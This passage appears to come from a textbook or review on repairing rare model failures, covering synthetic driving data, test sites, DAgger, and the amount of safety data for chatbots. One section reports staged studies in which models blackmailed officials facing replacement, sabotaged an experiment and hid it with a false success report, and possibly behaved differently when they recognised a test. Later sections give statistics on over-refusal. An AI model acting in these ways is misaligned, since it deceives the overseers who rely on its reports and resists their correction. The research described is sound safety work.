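A driving model may also need a better action for a scene already in its training data. *RefineDrive* (2026) runs a capable driving model on its own training scenes and uses a simulator to replay each path the model chose. It keeps the paths that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. It then constructs a correction for each one, fine-tunes the model on these corrections, and trains it further with reinforcement learning. This gives the model examples of mistakes it actually makes, but no new scenes. The two checks also miss many kinds of bad driving. For example, a car that brakes for no reason can pass both.

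### Generating the missing case

Even Mobileye's archive of millions of hours has gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fill them with generated video of, for example, unusual debris on the road. The generator can show the same scene at night, in rain or in snow. They don't report how much the generated video improves the driving model.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, did measure the effect of generated video, on a detector that locates objects using six cameras. They worked with nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings with 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes. Each round had five steps:

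1. They tested the detector on the validation scenes, selected the 75 with the lowest scores and noted which kinds of object it detected badly in each.
2. For each selected scene, software retrieved 16 clips from the training scenes with a similar road layout and similar movement of the car.
3. An agent based on a GPT-6 model edited the first frame of each clip by changing the weather or inserting objects, and it looked at the result before making another edit.
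4. A video generator turned the edited frame into labelled video from all six cameras.
5. They trained the detector on the real data and all the generated video so far, then tested it again.

An image editor may draw a cyclist larger or further to the left than requested, so a label based on the request would be wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore used a second vision-language model to locate the object in the finished picture, and software fitted the label to the object as drawn.

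The final detector reached a mean average precision of 45.98, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. This was 4.09 points above a baseline that used about twice as many synthetic frames. The gain on unfamiliar roads is probably smaller, because the team chose the new data to suit half of the validation scenes and also used those scenes in the final score, although no validation image entered training. The team was also targeting half of all scenes, which is much broader than a rare failure.

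### SafeFix

In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) carried out a complete repair on the simpler task of deciding whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They trained image classifiers on 80,000 celebrity photographs and tested them on another 20,000.

GPT-4 proposed attributes to check for failures, such as hair colour, skin tone and expression. Existing annotations and a model that answers questions about pictures supplied the values for each picture. A value counted as a failure if fewer than 5% of the pictures had it and the classifier's accuracy on them was more than one percentage point below its overall accuracy. Red-haired people made up 3.11% of the training pictures, and ResNet-18, a common image network, had an accuracy of 89.01% on them, compared with 90.68% overall. The other two targets were brown skin and sad expressions.

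Xu and colleagues then edited real training photographs. Software traced the soft outlines of each picture, and the image generator Stable Diffusion redrew it within those outlines, changing the attributes but keeping the lipstick label. A vision-language model checked that each requested attribute was present and that the label was still correct. They discarded pictures that failed any check and used the remaining 70% to 80% for training. Generating 1,000 pictures took about an hour, and checking them took ten minutes.

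The table gives overall accuracy after adding 1,000 pictures and retraining. HiBug, an earlier method, generates pictures from a text description alone and doesn't filter them.

| Network | No added pictures | HiBug | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.68% | 90.93% | 91.69% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.07% | 87.60% | 87.65% |
| CLIP | 89.85% | 90.03% | 90.72% |

For ResNet-18, using the outlines without the filter gave 91.35% and using the filter without the outlines gave 91.15%, so each helped. The number of failing groups fell from ten to four. With ViT-B/16, however, SafeFix was barely better than HiBug.

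It is less clear that the repair worked mainly on its targets. In a run with 10,000 added pictures, ResNet-18 correctly classified eight or nine more of the 621 red-haired people in the test set. Overall accuracy at that scale rose by about one percentage point, or roughly 200 pictures, so nearly all of the gain was outside the red-haired group. Xu and colleagues also report that the group's starting accuracy in this run was 90.02%, which is too close to the overall figure to count as a failure under their rule.

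A second task, with ten kinds of object, gives better evidence of a targeted effect. After Xu and colleagues added 100 pictures, accuracy on objects with a fabric texture rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, while accuracy on pictures with a rocky background, which they hadn't targeted, stayed the same. But the fabric percentages match 27 and 31 correct answers out of 41, so the improvement may be only four pictures.

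Another experiment tested whether the diagnosis matters. Xu and colleagues trained a network from random weights, using the architecture of CLIP, a well-known image model. Red and yellow hair were both rare, but only yellow hair also had low accuracy. Adding generated pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 percentage points. Adding red-haired pictures lowered accuracy on the red-haired group by 0.81 points, although it improved some other groups and the overall score.

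Perhaps the network had little left to learn about red hair, so the added pictures mostly introduced their own artefacts. But a drop of 0.81 percentage points among 621 people is five people, and retraining the same network from a different random start could plausibly change that many answers. The loss for red hair is therefore weak evidence of harm, and the experiment's main support for diagnosing a failure before generating data is the gain for yellow hair. Like the driving experiment, this one used the same validation set to identify the failures and to measure the repair.

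### Clean pictures and accidental cues

Generated examples can be cleaner than the real situations they stand for, so a model trained on them may learn an easy version of the problem and still fail on blurred, dark or ambiguous cases. SafeFix prompted its generator for "best quality, extremely detailed" pictures and told it to avoid low resolution. The filter also removed pictures when the vision-language model gave no clear answer, which often happened with faces whose sadness was too ambiguous for even people to judge reliably.

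A side experiment suggests that the remaining pictures were easier. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 8,000 generated pictures and tested it on another 2,000, where it scored 91.21%. The network trained on 80,000 real photographs, ten times as many, scored a similar 90.68% on real ones. The comparison is indirect, because the two test sets may differ in other ways, such as how many of the people wear lipstick. A team can guard against generated pictures being too easy by adding blur, glare or dirt to them and by measuring the fix on real examples.

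The other hazard is an accidental cue, a detail that many of the new examples share and that the model learns instead of the intended feature. In one of SafeFix's failed edits, the generator was supposed to turn a person's hair red, but it left the hair unchanged and gave the background a reddish tint. If enough pictures like that passed the filter, the model could learn to treat a reddish background as a sign of red hair.

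A cue does the most harm when it predicts the answer. SafeFix edited pictures of people with and without lipstick in the same way, so a reddish background would do little to predict lipstick. A driving team that adds thousands of clips in which every car is parked doesn't have this protection. If most of the clips happen to show a painted kerb, the model may learn to classify any car beside one as parked, including a car that is about to pull out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe such shortcuts as rampant in driving models. In their example, a model decides whether to stop or go by copying the surrounding drivers, ignoring why they stopped. They give no measurements, and SafeFix's reddish background shows only that a cue can get into the data, not that a network learned it.

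The remedy is to add counterexamples that share the cue but need a different answer, such as cars waiting in traffic beside the same painted kerbs.

### Paired prompts for language models

Developers of language models can write such counterexamples directly. In paired data, each failing prompt has a harmless twin that resembles it as closely as possible but calls for a different response. For example, to stop GPT-4.1-Mini from recommending blades as prison survival tools, a developer could write a safe answer to the original request and a full, helpful answer to a twin that asks for a brief list of useful things to buy in a prison shop.

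Without the twin, the model can reduce its loss by becoming cautious whenever a prompt mentions prison. A simple classifier shows why. Let p be the probability with which it declines a prompt, given only that the prompt contains the word "prison". A harmful example pushes the weight for that word up in proportion to 1 − p, and a harmless one pushes it down in proportion to p. The total push is

- harmful prompts only: 1 − p, which reaches zero only when p = 1, so the classifier learns to decline every prompt that mentions prison;
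- harmful prompts with harmless twins: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = ½, where the word no longer helps to predict the answer.

To improve further, the classifier has to use the difference between the two prompts, which here is whether the list would include weapons. A language model is far more complicated, but the same imbalance affects its training.

SafeFix's edited faces also form pairs with the original photographs, but both pictures in a pair have the same label, so they train the network to detect lipstick regardless of hair colour. Paired harmful and harmless prompts have different answers, so they train the model to respond to the one thing that changed. A fix needs pairs with the same label when the model is reacting to something irrelevant, and pairs with different answers when it is missing something important.

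The method also works for failures unrelated to danger. If a developer wants to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from inventing a childhood in its Spring Festival essays, the twin can be a request for a short story in Chinese whose narrator remembers the festival, since invented memories are appropriate in fiction.

Text is much cheaper to produce than driving footage, and an agent called A3 generates both prompts of a pair automatically. However, pairs can introduce accidental cues. If the harmful prompts average forty words and the harmless ones twelve, the model can learn to tell them apart by length. The two prompts should therefore match in length, tone, language and format. Each prompt also needs its own correct answer, because pairing a harmless prompt with a needless refusal would train the model to refuse too often.

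## When is it worth staging the failure on purpose?

Searching and relabelling recordings works only if the recordings already contain the situation. Staging an edge case avoids that limit, but a staged example often costs more than one found by searching, so a team needs a reason to prefer it.

Teams often stage a failure because waiting for it to happen would take too long. If an event occurs once in 200 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will wait about two years to encounter it once. The wait for each new failure also grows as a team finds more of the rare ones. NVIDIA compares this with the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle about how long it takes to complete a set by random draws. Suppose that 100 equally likely situations each cause a failure and that the fleet encounters one of them every day. On average, it takes 69 days to encounter 50 different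 situations and 519 days to encounter all 100, including 100 days for the last one alone. If some situations are rarer than others, completing the set takes even longer.

Waiting can also be dangerous. If a failure could injure somebody, a team that relies on the fleet for examples exposes people to that failure.

Staging also gives engineers control, which can justify it even for fairly common events. Suppose a car has failed to detect three fallen riders, all on unlit roads in the rain. The recordings can't show whether the darkness or the rain caused the failures. On a test site, engineers can keep a dummy in the same place and change only the light. When a fleet can supply thousands of varied clips, as Tesla's did for parked cars, this control is the main benefit of staging.

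### Closed test sites

Waymo (2020) describes Castle, its 113-acre test site on a former air force base in California, which has avenues, driveways, roundabouts and a railway crossing. Staff stage scenes there, such as a person stepping out of a portable toilet into the street or a pile of rubbish falling from the truck ahead, and repeat them with variables changed. Consumer Reports describes a demonstration in which four performers played a sloppy moving crew unpacking boxes. By 2020 Waymo had more than 40,000 scenarios, not counting variations. Some occur once in hundreds of millions of miles, and some are situations that Waymo had imagined but never encountered on public roads. The ideas came from national crash databases, test drivers' experiences and engineers with a new function to test.

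Using real people limits how dangerous a scene can be, so Waymo replaces them with mannequins in riskier scenes (Waymo, 2022). Most often it stages an event on the track, records it, and then changes the positions or speeds of the other road users in simulation until the car has to brake or swerve urgently. It builds the whole scene in simulation for high speeds, unusual junctions and specialised vehicles. Nuro, another self-driving company, uses moving platforms as well as actors at its Las Vegas track, for example to stage pedestrians crossing at night from a hidden spot. Companies can also stage scenes away from a permanent site, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin, Texas.

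Waymo's two accounts are mostly about testing new software, and neither gives a before-and-after figure for a failure that staged data repaired.

### A test plan

Suppose that a car has failed to stop for an object lying in the road, and engineers want to know which conditions cause the failure. They choose five props, four light conditions, three approach directions and three speeds. Testing every combination takes

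5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 runs

At three minutes each, that is nine hours.

The complete set makes comparisons easy. Each speed appears in 60 runs, with the same combinations of props, light and directions, so the props can't explain a difference between speeds. If the car fails in 30 of the 45 runs at dusk but in only three of the other 135, the team knows it needs more examples at dusk.

Nine hours is optimistic, however. The 45 runs at dusk take two and a quarter hours, so if suitable light lasts half an hour each evening, they need five evenings. Adding four patterns of other traffic raises the total to 720 runs and 36 hours. The plan also tests each combination only once, so if the car fails half the time in one combination, the test has an even chance of missing it.

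A smaller plan can find many of the same problems. Engineers could start from one standard run and change one factor at a time, which takes 12 runs, or 36 minutes. But they would miss a failure that needs two changes together, such as a dark prop at dusk. A set of 20 carefully chosen runs can include every pair of values at least once and takes an hour. They can then test all the combinations around any failure they find. They can also continue in simulation, where, according to Waymo, hundreds of variations of a single track run take seconds.

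### Recovering from the system's own mistakes

Some rare situations arise from the system's own errors. Good human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car that has drifted towards the edge. When a model trained on those recordings drifts, it has little training for its new position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and can take it further off course.

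Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose that a learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations that the expert would also encounter. If its mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would make about ε × T mistakes in a run of T steps. But if one mistake can lead to many more, the expected number can be as high as

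ε × T²

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes per run and the second gives 10.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's corrections in the states that the learner actually reaches. A state is the complete situation at one moment, such as a car's position and heading on a particular road. The basic method has four steps:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
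2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every state that it reaches.
3. The team adds these states and actions to all the earlier data and trains the learner again.
4. The team repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the version that does best in validation.

An expert driver who stays on the road never demonstrates how to get back onto it. With DAgger, the learner drives to the edge of the road by mistake, and the expert's correction for that position becomes a training example.

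Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In a kart race, ordinary training on a human player's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger they added one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., ordinary training often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the system learned to get free.

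Mistakes in a game are harmless, but letting a real car make them safely requires a simulator, a closed site or an alert safety driver. DAgger's theoretical advantage over ordinary training also depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover within a few steps, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the task. If a single error is irreversible, DAgger may be no better than ordinary training.

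In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) produced similar off-course states without letting a car drift. At Waymo, they trained a driving model on recordings of about 60 days of continuous human driving. The model's input was a top-down drawing of the road and its users. In some examples, they shifted the car sideways and lengthwise by up to half a metre at the middle of its recorded path and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new position and back to the original end, giving the model a recovery to imitate.

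Bansal and colleagues discarded paths that curved too sharply but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. To stop the model from imitating those, they penalized collisions and leaving the road. They gave perturbed examples one tenth the weight of real ones in training to keep the model from swerving in normal driving, but they report no comparison with other weights.

The simulation tests compared five versions of the model on 20 variations of each situation. The imitation loss in the table measures how far the model's path is from the recorded one.

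| Training | Recovery from an off-course start | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 0 of 20 | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck |
| Perturbed examples added | Half | Collides about half the time |
| Penalties added as well | Half | Collides about half the time |
| The same, with half the weight on the imitation loss | All 20 | Collides about half the time |
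| The same, with the imitation loss left out at random for half the examples | All 20 | Collides in 10% of runs |

Perturbed examples alone helped the car recover only at lower starting speeds, and they weren't enough to get it safely past a parked car. Even the best version had a new problem behind a slow car. In two of the 20 runs, it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. On ordinary recordings, the basic model stayed closer to the human driver's path than the best version did, so a test that only compared paths would have ranked the basic model higher even though it drove worse.

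Moving a car in a drawing is easy, but a model that works from camera images needs a new image for every shift, showing the scene from a position where there was no camera.

### Simulators and generated scenes

A conventional simulator builds a scene from modelled roads, vehicles and people. The simulated driving dataset in *Cosmos 3* (2026) comes from such a simulator, with scenes created from text prompts. Its developers can produce many versions of one edge case, such as an encounter with an emergency vehicle, and control how many examples of each case they include.

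A generative world model instead produces the sensor data with a neural network trained on video. Waymo (2026) presents one that generates matching camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser light. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and can rerun a recorded drive along a new route. The examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. Waymo does not report how much these scenes have improved its driving.

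*M4World* (2026) gives numbers for trucks loaded with so many trees that branches hide almost all of the vehicle from behind. Its developers found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted their video generator by training a small set of added weights on an equal mix of rare and ordinary clips. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in varied conditions, mixed them with 50,000 real clips, and trained an object detector on the combined set.

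| Training data | Recall of tree-hauling trucks | Score on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The detector found one of the test's 99 labelled boxes before the fix and 69 after it, and its score on ordinary scenes didn't fall. But the test is small, and with so few real clips available, the boxes probably show only a handful of trucks, possibly including some that the generator had trained on. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so it wouldn't show whether the detector had begun to mistake roadside trees for trucks. The comparison doesn't include a detector trained on many copies of the few real clips, a fix that would have taken less work.

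Other work has found gains on real driving data, but for broad conditions rather than a single rare event. *Drive&Gen* (2025) reports that a driving model fine-tuned on both real and generated video did better on real rainy drives than one fine-tuned on real video alone. At night, the improvement appeared in predictions three and five seconds ahead. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) also reports that generated data helped most in difficult conditions, and still helped when the developers already had a large real dataset.

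### Scripted scenarios for language models

A developer can stage an event for a language model by writing it. In Anthropic's original tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, models worked for fictional companies, had harmless business goals and could send emails. Each company then planned to replace the model or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer in the tests sometimes responded with harmful acts, such as blackmailing an official.

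Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, staged a dispute at an AI laboratory. The tested model played a research agent that had objected to an experiment, and the project leader had overruled it. They ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a success. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did so in their 200 combined runs. Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they caution against using the results to rank models.

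Scripted scenarios also let researchers test one factor at a time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of the AI in a sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude, although the rate was still high. They suspect that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with behaviour learned from fiction.

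Training on staged scenarios was less successful. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of situations similar to their tests, in which the AI could reach its goal unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to do so only cut misbehaviour in the tests from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the staged tests no longer predicted well how the model would behave elsewhere.

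A less similar set of examples, in which an assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked better. With only three million tokens (words or parts of words), it matched the improvement on the staged tests and did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific trick that makes a model ignore its rules. For a broader failure, a developer should keep the staged scenarios for testing and train on something else.

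### Do staged events resemble real ones?

The main objection to staging is that the staged event may lack something that matters in the real one. A real moving crew might have a double-parked van and impatient drivers behind it, and a test site has these only if someone adds them. Waabi, a self-driving company that promotes mixed-reality testing, points out that closed sites have few props and that actors find it hard to repeat a complicated scene. A car might pass a test only because the site is uncluttered. A car trained on the recordings might also learn an accidental cue, such as the site's unusual road surface.

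Basing the staged scene on a real event reduces the problem. After driving among crowds in San Francisco and studying data on severe crashes, Waymo added tests in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. Harmless scenes recorded at the same site can help keep the system from treating an incidental cue, such as the road surface, as a sign of danger.

In simulation, the physics or the behaviour of other road users may also be wrong. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a generator guided to produce dangerous scenes can produce implausible ones, or many versions of the same few events. Better performance on those scenes might not improve safety on the road. The survey recommends filtering the scenes and testing the complete driving system in a simulator where its actions affect what happens next.

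Waymo also checks its simulator by recreating scenes on the track that its cars have already completed in simulation. But if only 20 randomly chosen scenes are checked and all of them match, the simulator could still be wrong about up to 14% of scenes, at 95% confidence. A simulator error does more harm when it hides a failure than when it shows a false one, because engineers will probably investigate a simulated crash and discover the mistake, but they have less reason to repeat a run that went well.

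Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Lynch and colleagues cite work on this problem, including a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Making scenarios more realistic helps, as Anthropic found when it revised Petri, but it doesn't remove the problem.

A developer can also compare runs in which the model mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. The rates are similar, so the runs give no sign that suspicion made the model behave better, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a substantial effect. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts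 with no stated suspicion, but acknowledge that this doesn't exclude subtler forms of recognition.

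## How much new data should be added?

Once a team has found or staged its examples, it needs to add enough that the ordinary data don't outweigh them and leave the failure in place, but not so many that the model begins to treat the rare situation as a common one. The team can measure the amount of corrective data, called the dose, as a number of examples or as a share of the data mixture, meaning the proportions of different kinds of examples used in training.

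### How extra examples change the odds

Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a fallen rider. The odds of a rider are then 1 to 9,999. To fix a failure, the team raises the share of such scenes in training to 10%, where the odds are 1 to 9. The odds have grown by a factor of

(1/9) ÷ (1/9,999) = 1,111

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this affects the model's output:

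odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier the evidence is in the rare case than in an ordinary one. Suppose that the camera picks up a low, dark shape in half of the scenes with a fallen rider and in 1% of all other scenes, which makes the ratio 50. Counting a million scenes of each kind gives the following:

| | On the road | In training |
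|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a fallen rider | 100 | 100,000 |
| Of these, scenes with a dark shape | 50 | 50,000 |
| Scenes with a dark shape and no rider | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Chance that a dark shape is a rider | 0.5% | 85% |

A model that fits its training data perfectly will therefore give a probability of about 85% that a dark shape is a rider, when the correct probability is about 0.5%. If the car brakes whenever the model's probability is above 50%, it will brake for all 10,049 dark shapes in a million real scenes, only 50 of which are riders.

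The damage occurs mostly in ambiguous cases. If the evidence is a million times more likely with a rider than without one, the true probability of a rider is already 99%, and raising the odds further hardly changes it. If the evidence strongly favours an empty road, the probability stays close to zero even with the raised odds. A test made up mostly of clear cases can therefore miss the problem.

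A team may also want some of this shift. Braking when the model's output exceeds 50% means braking whenever the true odds of a rider exceed 1 to 1,111, which is the right policy if missing a rider is 1,111 times as bad as braking for nothing. But a team that picks 10% because it is a round number has also picked that ratio, probably without noticing.

### Correcting the odds afterwards

Because the shift multiplies the odds by a known factor, the team can divide it out again. It is easier to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the division becomes a subtraction:

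corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − ln 1,111

The natural logarithm of 1,111 is about 7.0. An output of 85% has log-odds of about 1.7, and subtracting 7.0 gives −5.3, which is a probability of about 0.5%. The team can then choose a braking threshold based on how harmful each of the two mistakes is. The correction needs no retraining, but it depends on several assumptions.

The new examples must differ from real ones only in how often they appear. If riders staged on a test site are easier to see than real riders, the model learns the wrong likelihood ratio, and subtracting a constant can't correct it. Adding thousands of rubbish bags as counterexamples also violates this requirement, because it makes dark shapes much more common in the ordinary training scenes than they are on the road.

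The model's probabilities must also be accurate for the data it trained on. A large network trained repeatedly on the same hundred riders may output 99.9999% for anything similar. Subtracting 7.0 from the log-odds lowers that only to 99.9%.

Choosing the amount to subtract requires knowing the true frequency, which can change. In a city where one scene in 1,000 contains a fallen rider, the right amount is about 4.7. A car that still subtracts 7.0 there will underestimate the odds of a fallen rider by a factor of ten.

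Developers have to get the proportions of a chatbot's training data right before training. They can't correct a single output afterward, because the chatbot produces a refusal word by word and has no output that gives the probability that a request is harmful. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a dataset in which 60% of the answers are "I cannot answer this", when only 5% of answers in real use should be. The odds of a refusal in that dataset are more than 28 times too high, and OpenAI warns that the model will probably refuse too often.

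### Early dose experiments

The arithmetic shows which way too much new data pushes a model, but not how much to add, so researchers have trained the same model on different amounts and compared the results. In an early experiment of this kind, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) took small language models that did well on a standard test but badly on a modified version of it, and fine-tuned them on up to 1,000 of the modified examples. Each larger set included all the examples in the smaller ones, so differences in the results were less likely to come from chance in which examples were picked.

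In most of the tests, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the last test in the table, it had to answer questions about a passage. The gap is the difference between a model's scores on the standard and modified tests before fine-tuning.

| Modification | Dose | Share of the gap closed | Score on the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
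| A meaningless phrase added, such as "and true is true" | 100 | Over 90% | Stayed high |
| Spelling mistakes, or a very long first sentence | Up to 1,000 | Little | Unchanged |
| Sentences that involve numbers | 100 for one model, 750 for another | All | Fell substantially |
| A distracting sentence added to the passage | 400 | Over 60% | Fell by about 7% |

The hundred examples that taught a model to ignore "and true is true" were less than 0.03% of its original training data. So few may have been enough because the model could already do the task and only needed to learn that the phrase was irrelevant. For spelling mistakes, adding more examples made little difference, which is a sign to stop collecting data and change something else, such as the model's design.

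The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 sentences, so its improvement on numbers probably came from accidental cues in the data. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and that 95% of those had the same answer. Three simple rules got 82% of the dataset right. When a few examples raise a score sharply, the model may have found such a cue, especially if its score elsewhere falls. Liu and colleagues also warn against data in which nearly every example has the same label, because the model may learn to give that label every time. They fine-tuned on modified examples alone. Mixing old examples into the training, known as replay, would probably have limited the losses, and a small amount is sometimes enough.

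*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early study of how much safety data to add when fine-tuning chatbots. They fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. Without safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training data.

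When 2,000 safety examples made up 9% of the training data, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Its scores on three standard benchmarks changed by less than half a percentage point, so a team that checked only general ability for side effects would have missed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

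The wording of the examples mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") remained more willing to follow harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. When the added examples are phrased differently from the requests that cause failures, more of them are therefore needed, or they may never be enough.

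*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar but larger experiment on Meta's own chatbot. The developers used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples each time and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As they added more safety examples, the average safety score improved and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. With all the safety examples, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test, but the rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet. The odds calculation predicts this pattern of little change in clear cases and many errors in ambiguous ones.

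In the sample answers, the change happens at different doses for different prompts. Asked for spicy jokes for a comedy roast, the model supplied them at doses up to 10%. At 25% it refused at first, then offered some milder jokes, and at 50% it only refused. When a user set up a role-play about pizza that included the word "abomination", the model played along at every dose up to 50% and objected to the language at 100%. Asked about "sex in a pan", which is a dessert, the model wrongly described it as an Asian savoury dish at low doses. From 10% it took the question to be about sex, and at 50% it called the question offensive. There is only one sample per dose, but a team that tuned the dose on a single borderline prompt could have chosen very different doses depending on the prompt.

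Larger models seem to need less new data. In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), training on 80 written questions and answers was enough to shift the behaviour of GPT-3, an early large language model, on sensitive topics. The effect, as judged by human raters, grew with the size of the model. Meta later reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that models with 8 billion weights needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to become comparably safe. An amount of data chosen by testing on a small model may therefore be too much for the larger model the team plans to release.

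### What newer experiments add

Recent studies have repeated the basic finding on newer models. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that each additional batch of safety examples helped less while needless refusals rose, and that small, carefully selected samples gave a better balance. Researchers have also found that the harm from adding many examples depends heavily on what the examples contain.

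*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. Kim and Kim split each training answer to a harmful request into a refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is dangerous. They trained four models on refusals alone, explanations alone or both, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, properly answered harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

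| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

With bare refusals, an eightfold increase in the number of examples lowered the share of harmless prompts that the model answered usefully by 28 percentage points. It barely reduced compliance with harmful requests, because that was already only 2% to 3% at 256 examples. With explanations alone, the same increase had hardly any effect on the harmless prompts. A bare refusal is nearly the same sentence whatever the request, so it gives the model no information about what made the request harmful. Kim and Kim argue that the model then relies on superficial cues such as the word "shoot".

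Even with explanations, the amount of new data matters. With explanations only, the share of harmless prompts that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered fell from 71% to 56% over the same range. The absolute rates are somewhat low because Kim and Kim counted an otherwise helpful answer as a refusal if it contained a disclaimer. If the amount of general data stayed at 1,024 examples, as in their main experiment, safety data rose from 20% to 67% of the total, far more than most developers would use.

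*Think Before Refusal* (2025) kept the safety examples but varied the share that included a written reflection on whether the request was harmful, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. As that share rose, Llama-2-7B refused fewer harmless prompts without becoming less safe.

The other main way to make a large amount of new data tolerable is to add harmless look-alikes, though the balance between the two still matters. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one harmless prompt for each harmful one. In models with 8 billion weights, the look-alikes cut refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack from 74–84% to 30–51%. But the share of real attacks that succeeded on one test rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful training prompts were chosen for difficulty, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random. The look-alikes therefore undid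 part of the fix, and the models still refused many harmless prompts.

The amount of general data can matter as much as the amount of corrective data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, 2026) learned this by accident while training a small Brazilian Portuguese chatbot. They increased the refusal examples to 1,539 but left the general examples at 200, so the general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The model then refused 17 of 34 harmless test prompts, nearly twice as many as before. When they restored the proportion with 1,700 general examples, it refused eight.

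Menezes and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, keeping the refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed while varying the share of general examples from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts at shares up to 30%, but failed to refuse one or two at higher shares. On the 34 harmless prompts, the fall was from 11 refusals to two, which would rarely happen by chance, but the later rise from two to four may be due to chance. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that they used few test prompts and trained only once at each setting. Adding general examples also made training longer, so the proportions weren't the only thing that changed. They recommend a share of about 40%, which is best treated as a starting point for models of the size they tested.

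More corrective data can make the original failure worse. In *DataRx* (2026), a small number of examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more of them sometimes raised it again. The proposed explanation is that the examples covered too few kinds of danger, so the model overfitted to those kinds. If this guess is right, the number of different situations in the new data matters more than the number of examples.

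### A3: an automated search for the mixture

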